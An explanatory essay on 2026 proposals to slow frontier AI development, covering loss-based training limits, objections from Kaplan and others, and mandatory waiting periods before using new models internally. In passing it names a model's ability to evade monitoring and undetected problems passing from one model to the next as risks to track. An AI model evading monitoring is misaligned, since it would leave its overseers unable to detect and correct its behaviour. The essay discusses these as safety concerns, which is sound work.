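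A developer can predict the loss of a large run before starting it, but can't reliably predict a dangerous capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5 and proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This would protect against capabilities that no one has thought to test for. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, but does not know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them today.

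That admission also describes the main difficulty in choosing a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the published curve: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". A scaling law gives no basis for treating 0.70 as more dangerous than 0.75.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5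 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also warns that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may carry more risk of unintended behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard.

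The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious. If Ivanov's estimate applied to the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a cap made developers shift all their effort to post-training. Besides loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would be harder to get around, but the added measurements require testing a trained model, so they can't give the same advance warning.

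### Waiting periods

Even if nobody can be sure of predicting a jump, developers can leave time to study each new model before relying on it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation with a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.

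The wait would not depend on forecasting any particular ability. It would cover one of the most consequential kinds of internal use, in which an undetected problem in one model could affect the next. But the wait alone would not stop staff from using the model for other work, and evaluators could still spend the 90 days testing for the wrong things.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026) supports waiting periods but estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and 14 days by about two weeks. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Häggström (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and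 thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Fourteen days is enough to run existing benchmarks and investigate surprising results, but far too short for a new trial like the one on biological attacks, which took researchers most of a year.
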